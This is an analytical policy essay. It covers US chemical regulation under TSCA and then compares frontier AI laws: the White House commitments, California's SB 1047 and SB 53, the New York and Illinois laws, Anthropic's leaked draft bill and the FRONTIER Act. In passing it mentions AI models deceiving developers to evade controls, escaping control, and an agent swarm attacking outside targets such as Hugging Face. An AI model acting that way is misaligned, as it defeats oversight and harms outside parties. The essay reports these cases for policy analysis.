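In 2024 the EPA issued rules on five of the first ten chemicals: asbestos, methylene chloride, perchloroethylene, carbon tetrachloride and trichloroethylene. It had issued about as many in the previous forty years. By mid-2026 it still had to finalize rules on three others and propose rules for fourteen chemicals, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. In the nine and a half years after the law passed, no court had ruled on any rule that followed the new evaluation process, according to the firm's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*.

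The first ruling went badly for the EPA. The agency had banned most uses of methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent whose fumes have killed workers. The American Chemistry Council and two companies challenged the ban, and the caption of *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* (2024) also lists the Sierra Club, an environmental group, as a challenger. In May 2025, under the new administration, the EPA told the court it would stop defending two of its legal positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

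On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out both the rule and the EPA's finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that the law requires "substantial evidence" for such rules, a more demanding standard than agencies usually face. The same court had used that standard against the asbestos ban in 1991. Congress kept it in the 2016 Lautenberg Act, so opponents of regulation were still protected without having to win a new clause.

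Most of the other rules are also in doubt. The EPA is rewriting those on perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride, and companies have sued over the trichloroethylene rule. As of mid-2026, the Fifth Circuit had not yet decided a challenge to the asbestos rule. The EPA has also proposed leaving some uses and exposures out of future evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

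In May 2026, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, sent back a separate rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because it did too little about waste and water. The rule stays in force while the EPA reconsiders it, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* (2026).

The chemical industry got some certainty from the 2016 law, though less than it wanted, and kept the right to contest each rule. The public got a requirement that the EPA examine old chemicals, which it hardly did before. But states lost some power over the chemicals on which the EPA has acted, in return for federal rules that may not last. The law still seems better than its predecessor, mainly because the limits on preemption let states keep regulating chemicals on which the EPA has not acted. A clearly stronger law probably could not have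 passed, since Republicans controlled both chambers and the Boxer–Markey bill had no realistic chance.

Congress can still revise the 2016 bargain on chemicals. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, warning that an overhaul under discussion would expose children to more toxic chemicals, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

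## From voluntary commitments to state law in California, New York and Illinois

Congress had an old chemicals law to amend in 2016, but it had no law on frontier AI, so the first national rules were promises from companies. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

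### Who kept the White House commitments

The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study the risks to society, and use AI on major social problems, but they did not have to show that they had done any of this.

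In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and answered them for all 16 companies. They counted only what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole team discussed the rest.

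The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. No other company scored above 53%, and Apple got 13%. The average is slightly inflated because companies that make no audio or images received full marks for labelling them. Without the labelling commitment, the average falls to about 47%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report averages of both 17% and 23%, because they give Palantir conflicting scores, but either way at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outside reports of flaws and 35% on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

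A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored badly. Although a legislator would normally treat silence as a bad sign, an honest company may have good reason to keep quiet about security. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published something about how they protect their model weights.

The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments. OpenAI later described the commitments as having "reinforced our existing practices". Like the early Responsible Care codes, the commitments had no outside verification.

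### California's SB 1047

California tried to go much further in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The text that both chambers passed in late August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), included these duties:

- Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check.
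- A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from an AI acting with little supervision.
- From 2026, an outside auditor had to check the developer's compliance every year, and the developer had to publish a redacted report.
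- Developers had to tell the attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours. These included the theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone had yet come to harm.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and industry trade associations opposed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of an earlier version, that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. In a letter to the state's leaders, Bengio and Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and their colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

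On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators adopted all of its amendments, and said it might or might not do so if they adopted only some.

### Enforcement before or after a disaster

The version Anthropic criticised would have let the attorney general seek penalties from a developer with an inadequate safety protocol even if its model had harmed nobody. Anthropic mainly asked for this power to be removed. Under its proposal, every developer would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it. The state could act before a catastrophe only if one was imminent or if a developer had no protocol, did not follow it or lied about it. If a catastrophe happened and a defect in the protocol had materially contributed, the developer would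 share the liability even if someone else had misused its model.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy, the first in the industry, was less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months drafting it, but the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities. A new state agency without experience of building models could easily do worse, and its mistakes would have the force of law. Liability would leave the choice of precautions to the people who knew the most. It might also win over people who doubted the danger, since they would pay nothing unless they turned out to be wrong.

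Anthropic also argued that a developer should be held responsible for crimes other people commit with its model, because the developer can in principle train the model to refuse. By contrast, courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it.

The weakness of relying on liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of enabling an attack that does $500 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would remove the danger. The public would want the safeguard because it prevents an expected $500 million of damage a year. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, and the safeguard isn't worth buying. Compulsory insurance would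 help if insurers could estimate the risk and survive the claim. Anthropic later mentioned insurance as one possible mechanism.

Comparing developers with best practice is also a problem, because their own habits would largely define it. If every developer skipped a test, none would look worse than its competitors. American courts can find a whole industry's custom negligent, but a plaintiff would have to persuade them that it is.

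Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophes also depended on someone in government being able to recognize one in advance. But Anthropic wanted to abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, the state office that would have reviewed developers' safety documents. It also wanted to limit the bill's whistleblower protection to employees who reported false statements or breaches of the company's protocol. An employee who believed that a model was dangerous even though the company was following its protocol would have had to rely on existing law.

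In August 2024 Anthropic objected to detailed rules but wrote that they might make sense in as little as two or three years. In June 2026 it published the framework that would let government block dangerous releases. The company changed its position roughly when it had said it might, which is some evidence that its argument about timing was sincere. But an early law would also have had advantages, since SB 1047's first audits would have been due in the year that Mythos appeared.

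### The amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The attorney general could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its most important tasks to an existing agency. Developers had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. A court judging whether a developer had taken such care could consider the quality of its safety protocol.

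Anthropic had asked for much of this, but Wiener did not accept everything it wanted. He kept the identity checks on large customers of cloud computing companies and the 72-hour deadline. The attorney general could still ask a court, before any harm had occurred, to order a developer to stop.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic added that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask him to sign.

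OpenAI (2024) came out against the bill the same day, arguing that weapons and national security were federal matters, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly fair, because although OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, it would have had the same objection to almost any state law on the subject.

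Anthropic agreed that the federal government might ideally handle these risks but doubted that Congress would act in time. More than two years later, there is still no general federal statute on frontier AI. Whatever OpenAI intended, opposing a state law in favour of a federal one meant having neither for at least that long.

The amendments, made to satisfy one company, did little to win over the other opponents. Google and Meta had already written to Wiener with their concerns, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told him the bill would hinder innovation and investment. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged in a letter to the Assembly's speaker that the new version was better but still saw "substantial problems" in its basic design.

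Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He mainly objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", rather than with Anthropic's view that the state should mostly wait for harm.

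Newsom's objection to strict standards fits his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 better than his complaint about size does. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, sets hardly any such standards. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047 and reserves most of its duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. It applies to fewer companies than a rule based on a model's dangers would, and perhaps to fewer than SB 1047 would have.

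### Independent advice between the two bills

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They and their colleagues published a draft report in March 2025, asked for comments, and issued the final version in June. The report's lead writers were Scott Singer and Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the study of the White House commitments.

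Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which the state would use the industry's expertise, protect whistleblowers, collect reports of harm, have outsiders check companies' claims, and require companies to publish information. They did not support or oppose any bill. Their historical cases included tobacco companies that suppressed research and oil companies whose internal documents described the risks of climate change, though they noted that AI companies do not necessarily have the same motives.

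They also reviewed the evidence that had emerged since the veto and concluded that there was more reason to worry that AI might help novices make weapons or might escape human control. Much of this evidence came from the companies, including reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that their latest models were close to, or might have reached, the companies' own danger thresholds. Independent experts could weigh this evidence more neutrally than the companies, but they could not replace it, which is a good argument for laws that make companies publish it.

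Afterwards, both sides cited the experts. Anthropic said that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet quoted the experts' warning against basing rules on company size. The report gave legislators a standard that no company had written, which let them see where the bill departed from it, but it did not settle the argument.

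### What was left in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) departed from the report mainly on verification. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also say to what extent outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any.

According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote, legislators made several changes to the bill late in the process. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped the requirement that companies publish assessments of models used only in-house, and they required companies to report most incidents only if they caused actual harm. Finally, they barred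 cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so no California city can now regulate that risk the way Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA research.

The table compares Anthropic's requests during the debate on SB 1047 with the two bills.

| Subject | Anthropic's position, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the safety plan | Up to the company | Had to reflect reasonable care | Up to the company |
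| Outside audits | Not mentioned | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees only | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Remove | Kept | None |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Quality of the plan counts | Quality of the plan counts | No provision |

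SB 53 came close to what Anthropic had wanted a year earlier, except on liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. This does not prove that Anthropic caused the outcome, since the veto had already pushed Wiener towards a milder bill. But Anthropic had said in August 2024 that a law needed "harder incentives" as well as transparency, because otherwise companies could publish very weak plans and risk only public disapproval. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, it asked for more detail about tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, but did not mention liability. Legislators had dropped most enforcement before harm occurs partly because liability would replace it, and then passed a law with neither. If a company offers one safeguard in exchange for another, legislators should make sure the same bill includes the replacement.

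Mandatory audits may have been achievable. Both chambers had approved them in SB 1047, and Newsom did not object to them in his veto message. He might have vetoed them anyway, and trade associations were already complaining that SB 53 was too strict, but nobody seems to have tested how he would respond.

### What a law adds to a published promise

Anthropic said that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. This is largely true of the leading developers. In the study of the White House commitments, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all published safety evaluations of their main models before any law required it. Making such practices mandatory still changes a few things.

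A developer that ignores its own framework now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a summary by the California Legislature. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, and it is trivial for the largest developers. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more. The penalty may also encourage companies to promise less, since a developer could comply by promising and running five tests but would break the law by promising ten and running nine.

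SB 53 also applies to developers that have published little. None of the other 11 companies in the study, including Microsoft, had published safety evaluations that the researchers could credit. But some low-scoring companies largely don't develop models, so the law will not affect them. In practice it affects the few large developers that lag behind the others, and any company that reaches the frontier later.

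Anthropic's best argument is that developers may cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as competition grows. A legal duty makes that harder but not impossible. A developer can weaken its framework whenever it likes, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text seems to allow a company to drop a safeguard, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later. Unlike a signatory of the White House commitments, though, the company can't stay silent about the change.

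SB 53 is weakest at collecting early warnings. A developer generally doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights until it has led to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report even if nobody had been hurt. Nuclear operators learn much of what they know from INPO's reports of problems that hurt nobody. SB 53 does have one useful exception, which requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

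### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It applied to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for their models' final training runs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company still had concerns after giving feedback on the bill. He criticised its broad definition of a safety incident and its 72-hour deadline, and he thought its fines, which could reach millions of dollars for minor violations, endangered smaller companies. He wanted state bills to stick to transparency, and ideally he wanted a single national rule.

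The bill's author replied that a company spending $100 million on training is not small, that courts rarely impose maximum fines for minor breaches, and that financial firms already report cyberattacks within 72 hours. The first reply was the strongest, because the bill's spending threshold excluded nearly all small companies. Clark's point about definitions was more reasonable, since requiring a company to report every minor malfunction may make the serious ones harder to notice.

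According to Bommasani and colleagues, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering requiring annual outside audits in mid-2025. Of the two final laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation. A developer that sells its models nationwide may have to comply with Illinois law whatever its home state requires, so one state can raise the standard for all such developers unless Congress overrides it.

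These laws are too new to have much of a record. California's has been in force since January 2026, and much of what it produces will stay confidential because the public records law does not cover incident reports, whistleblowers' reports or companies' assessments of the models they use in-house. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals of the incidents it reviews. Outsiders can still examine the frameworks and the reports on new models. Researchers could repeat the White House study's questions about public reporting and compare the answers with those from 2024. If the companies the law covers have improved no more than the others, the law has probably added little to what they were already willing to publish.

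## Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026

Two federal proposals that circulated in 2026 would each eliminate much of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted on frontier AI. One was the FRONTIER Act, the House bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The other was Anthropic's draft bill. A year earlier, Anthropic had endorsed California's law and said it hoped states would keep passing stronger ones.

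### How the draft became public

Anthropic gave its draft to a small number of congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico relied on three unnamed sources. Politico did not report which members had received the draft or whether any planned to introduce it. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft, described it as the company's June framework written as a bill, and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

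Safety advocates attacked the draft over the following weekend. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a long public post that federal policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, and that parts of it needed work. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the post and disputed it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

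### The bills already before Congress

The House bill began as the 4 June discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and that Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. Under their draft, a federal agency would license the private auditors of AI developers and set rules for the auditors' methods and conflicts of interest.

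Bullock considers this one of the draft's main strengths. Illinois also requires audits, but its law lets developers pay their auditors and gives the state no explicit power to set detailed standards, so he expects auditors there to compete by being lenient. Some in the industry objected that the federal version was too aggressive, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Besides preemption, Bullock objected that a developer could hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the auditor's advice without clearly breaking the law.

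Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). The bill narrowed the June draft's preemption to three subjects but dropped the three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress repealed it. It also gave the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to stop a model, which does not appear in Bullock's list of the June draft's main safety provisions. ARI gave its verdict in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

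The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the terms in mid-September. Developers would owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophes, the government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

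### The two texts clause by clause

The table compares Anthropic's draft, as Politico and Hashim described it, with the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since announced a revised version.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies a block | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
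| Causes that count | A biological weapon, a model escaping control, a cyberattack | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes by an unsupervised model |
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence, which Commerce can revoke |
| Who can block a model | A federal judge | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Power to set and update standards | None | Minimum requirements, with a review every year |
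| Whistleblowers | Developers must protect them | No provision |
| States' power to suspend a model | Removed | Not mentioned |

Critics called the bill's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion too high, and the same criticism applies to the House bill. Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the figures from California law and that they left companies' liability intact, but he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. The debate had intensified after a summer incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal.

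Both texts let the government act before harm happens, but only if the risk is imminent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet in 6 to 12 months. A danger that far off is hard to call imminent, so neither text would clearly have let the government act on his warning.

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for the yearly audits it requires of developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue. It also requires the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, to hire a licensed evaluator. To get a licence, an applicant must submit its methods, and Commerce must find the applicant independent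 and the methods adequate. Commerce must revoke the licence if advances in technology make those methods obsolete.

Hashim quotes Bullock's prediction that, without licensing, auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The payment rule doesn't prevent this, because a developer that can't pay extra for a good report can still hire a different auditor the next year. The FRONTIER Act only reduces the problem, since the developer still chooses among the licensed evaluators. The bill also protects those evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, which makes the licence the main check on them. It only partly closes the gap Bullock found in June, because a developer that answers its evaluator's reports on time but fixes nothing faces no penalty under the section on evaluators unless the danger becomes imminent.

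Cimino answered that Anthropic would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators. That would help, but it would bring back the differences between states that a federal law is supposed to remove.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft give an evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the evaluator determines that the risk exists, but under Anthropic's draft, according to Politico, they start when the evaluator finishes the assessment, which could be weeks later.

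Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to petition the federal district court in Washington to block a model, and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. This may matter less than he suggests, since the case would already be about a risk of catastrophe, but the harms the draft does list all count against a block.

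Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted courts to be able to act quickly, as they can over workplace and chemical hazards. He added that a power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but conceded that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace-safety law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that the worst AI accidents, unlike workplace ones, might be impossible to undo.

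Hashim reports that the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier positions. In 2025 it asked California to let regulators update the rules, and Amodei's case for waiting until 2026 was that detailed rules go out of date. Cimino suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the draft's other problems.

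The House bill would have a new under secretary write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The under secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but never lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law.

**State laws.** Anthropic's draft and the House's FRONTIER Act would both override state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but leave child-safety laws in place. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. In return, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. Unlike the House bill, Anthropic's draft would also bar state legislatures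 and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Cimino defended the language by saying that federal law often preempts state law, for example on nuclear safety, and that Anthropic had always wanted preemption to be narrow and to come with a very strong federal standard. He promised to rewrite the language. Mowshowitz answered that the draft's federal standard was not strong. The standard also falls short of the condition Anthropic set in June, that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as the company's framework. That framework would let an agency seek a ban on further releases if an evaluation was missing or the evaluator was unqualified, whereas the draft would allow a block only for an imminent catastrophe.

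Anthropic's draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act on security and automated AI research. Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, credits it with good provisions on companies' security and ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated research. The FRONTIER Act mainly requires developers to describe how they protect their model weights and to report thefts. Its list of causes of catastrophe doesn't mention automated research, although the first reason Amodei gives for slowing down is AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. Congress could adopt the draft's provisions on these risks and on whistleblowers without the rest.

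### When an evaluator finds a dangerous model

Suppose an evaluator is examining a model already on sale. On day 0 the evaluator concludes that the model could soon help someone make a biological weapon that would kill thousands. The full assessment will take ten more days. Under any law the developer can withdraw the model at once, and it may well do so, but the laws matter if the developer disagrees with the evaluator.

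Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must warn the Secretary of Commerce by day 3. The Secretary can issue a provisional order the same day, without hearing the developer first if there is no time, and the order takes effect when the developer receives it. Breaking the order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and prison for a wilful violation. The developer has until day 13 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary may choose an officer to conduct it. Commerce must rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires by day 48, or sooner if Commerce rules early, so the Secretary must issue a final order before it expires to keep the model off the market. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

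Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator finishes the assessment on day 10 and must warn Commerce by day 13. Commerce then prepares its own case and takes it to a judge. If Commerce takes five days to prepare the case and the judge takes five days to rule, the model comes off sale on day 23. If the case is ready to file and the judge rules overnight, the model could come off sale on day 14. Meanwhile, no other federal body or state court may intervene.

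No federal rule currently requires the evaluator to tell the government anything. If Commerce learns of the danger, it can try to use export controls, as it did in June, and the model could be unavailable within hours. A state could also ask its own courts to stop the model, though nobody knows whether it would succeed.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator must warn the government | By day 3 | By day 13 | No federal duty |
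| Who stops the model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Commerce, through export controls |
| Model comes off sale | Day 3 | Day 14 to 23 | Within hours, or never |
| A judge first examines the decision | After a final order, as late as day 48 | Before the model comes off sale | If the developer sues |

Under both bills, if the Secretary of Commerce receives the warning and does nothing, no other federal official can block the model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. Bullock points out that Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

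### The June export controls and the case for a judge

On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. The order also covered Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for all users, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). Amodei responded that government should be able to restrict dangerous models, but that the security concern behind this order was vague and rested on a misunderstanding. Politico described the decision as the product of a "whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and the company's executives. Bullock objects that the government improvised with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process, though he takes no position on whether the order was wise.

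Critics think this episode explains the draft. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote it mainly to protect itself after being targeted by a capricious administration. Mowshowitz, whom he quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. The clauses on the judge, the harm to the developer and the ban on other agencies fit that reading.

The timing fits that explanation less well, because Anthropic preferred courts to regulators well before it lost access to its own market. Its framework of 10 June already included the option of requiring an agency to sue instead of issuing an order, and in 2024 the company had asked California to leave most enforcement until after a disaster. But The Next Web reported that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court when it published the framework, so it had reasons to distrust the executive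 branch before 12 June.

It is also unclear whether the draft would have prevented the June order. Cimino said that it did not replace the government's export controls. According to Politico, it bars any "department, agency, or officer" other than Commerce from suspending a model. Both statements can be true, because Commerce issued the June order. The FRONTIER Act has a broader version of this protection, which makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as a lesser security flaw, could still avoid the hearing and the deadlines.

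Whatever Anthropic's motive, the case for involving a judge is serious. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could take a model off the market for up to 45 days, let the order lapse, and never face ordinary court review, because the bill allows such review only after a final order. Until then, a developer could bring only a constitutional claim. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but 45 days is a large part of the life of a model that its developer replaces within months. An administration that disliked a company could do it great damage, and could get concessions by threatening to.

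The example above allows a rough comparison of what each approach costs. Suppose half of all such warnings are wrong and a halt costs the developer and its customers $15 million a day. A false alarm that lasts 45 days then costs $675 million. Waiting for a judge would avoid that cost but leave a truly dangerous model on sale for up to 20 more days. The two approaches cost the same when each extra day on sale carries about $34 million of expected harm. That is a 3.4% daily chance of a disaster that does $1 billion of damage, the minimum in both bills, or a daily chance of about one in 3,000 if the damage is $100 billion. Waiting for the judge is therefore better for the smallest disasters the bills cover, and acting first is better for the largest.

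The arrangement that does best in this example lets the Secretary act at once and has a judge review the order within a week, but neither text contains it. Under that arrangement, the dangerous model would come off sale on day 3, and a false alarm would cost at most $105 million.

### Amodei's essays and his account of the draft

While the draft was with congressional offices, Anthropic's chief executive was publicly asking for much more than it contained. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons, the OpenAI incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. His plan had three steps:

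- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- The United States and its allies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from ever taking over its own development entirely, and would slow progress at the frontier. The risk assessments, tests and audits build on the June framework, and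 the other elements go beyond it. In the leaked draft, evaluators visit periodically. Cimino said some of the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out how, or whether, to turn them into legislation.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Anthropic called for a slower race, it was in the lead, had just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that binds everyone could protect the leader's position. But Karpf also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk reacted favourably, which is some evidence against that reading, since a rival that expected the plan to keep it in second place would have good reason to object. Because a favourable reaction commits a rival to nothing, Anthropic's willingness to take on the burden of giving outsiders the same access as employees is better evidence that it means what it says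 about evaluators.

Amodei gave his own account of the draft on 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said some congressional offices had asked for language that reflected Anthropic's approach, and his team had gone beyond its task by turning the concepts into a complete document. He described the document as less than a formal bill, said he had not read it, and admitted that its preemption language was too broad. He also said that the company's position had not changed and that he would personally join its lobbying in the coming months.

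The account is plausible, and congressional offices often ask outsiders for bill text. But it fits poorly with the spokesperson's October statement, which called the document a bill and urged Congress to act on its policies. The offices that received it also had no way of knowing that the chief executive had not read it. When a company's essays and its bill text differ, the text deserves more weight because staff can put it straight into a bill.

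### Smaller and open-source developers

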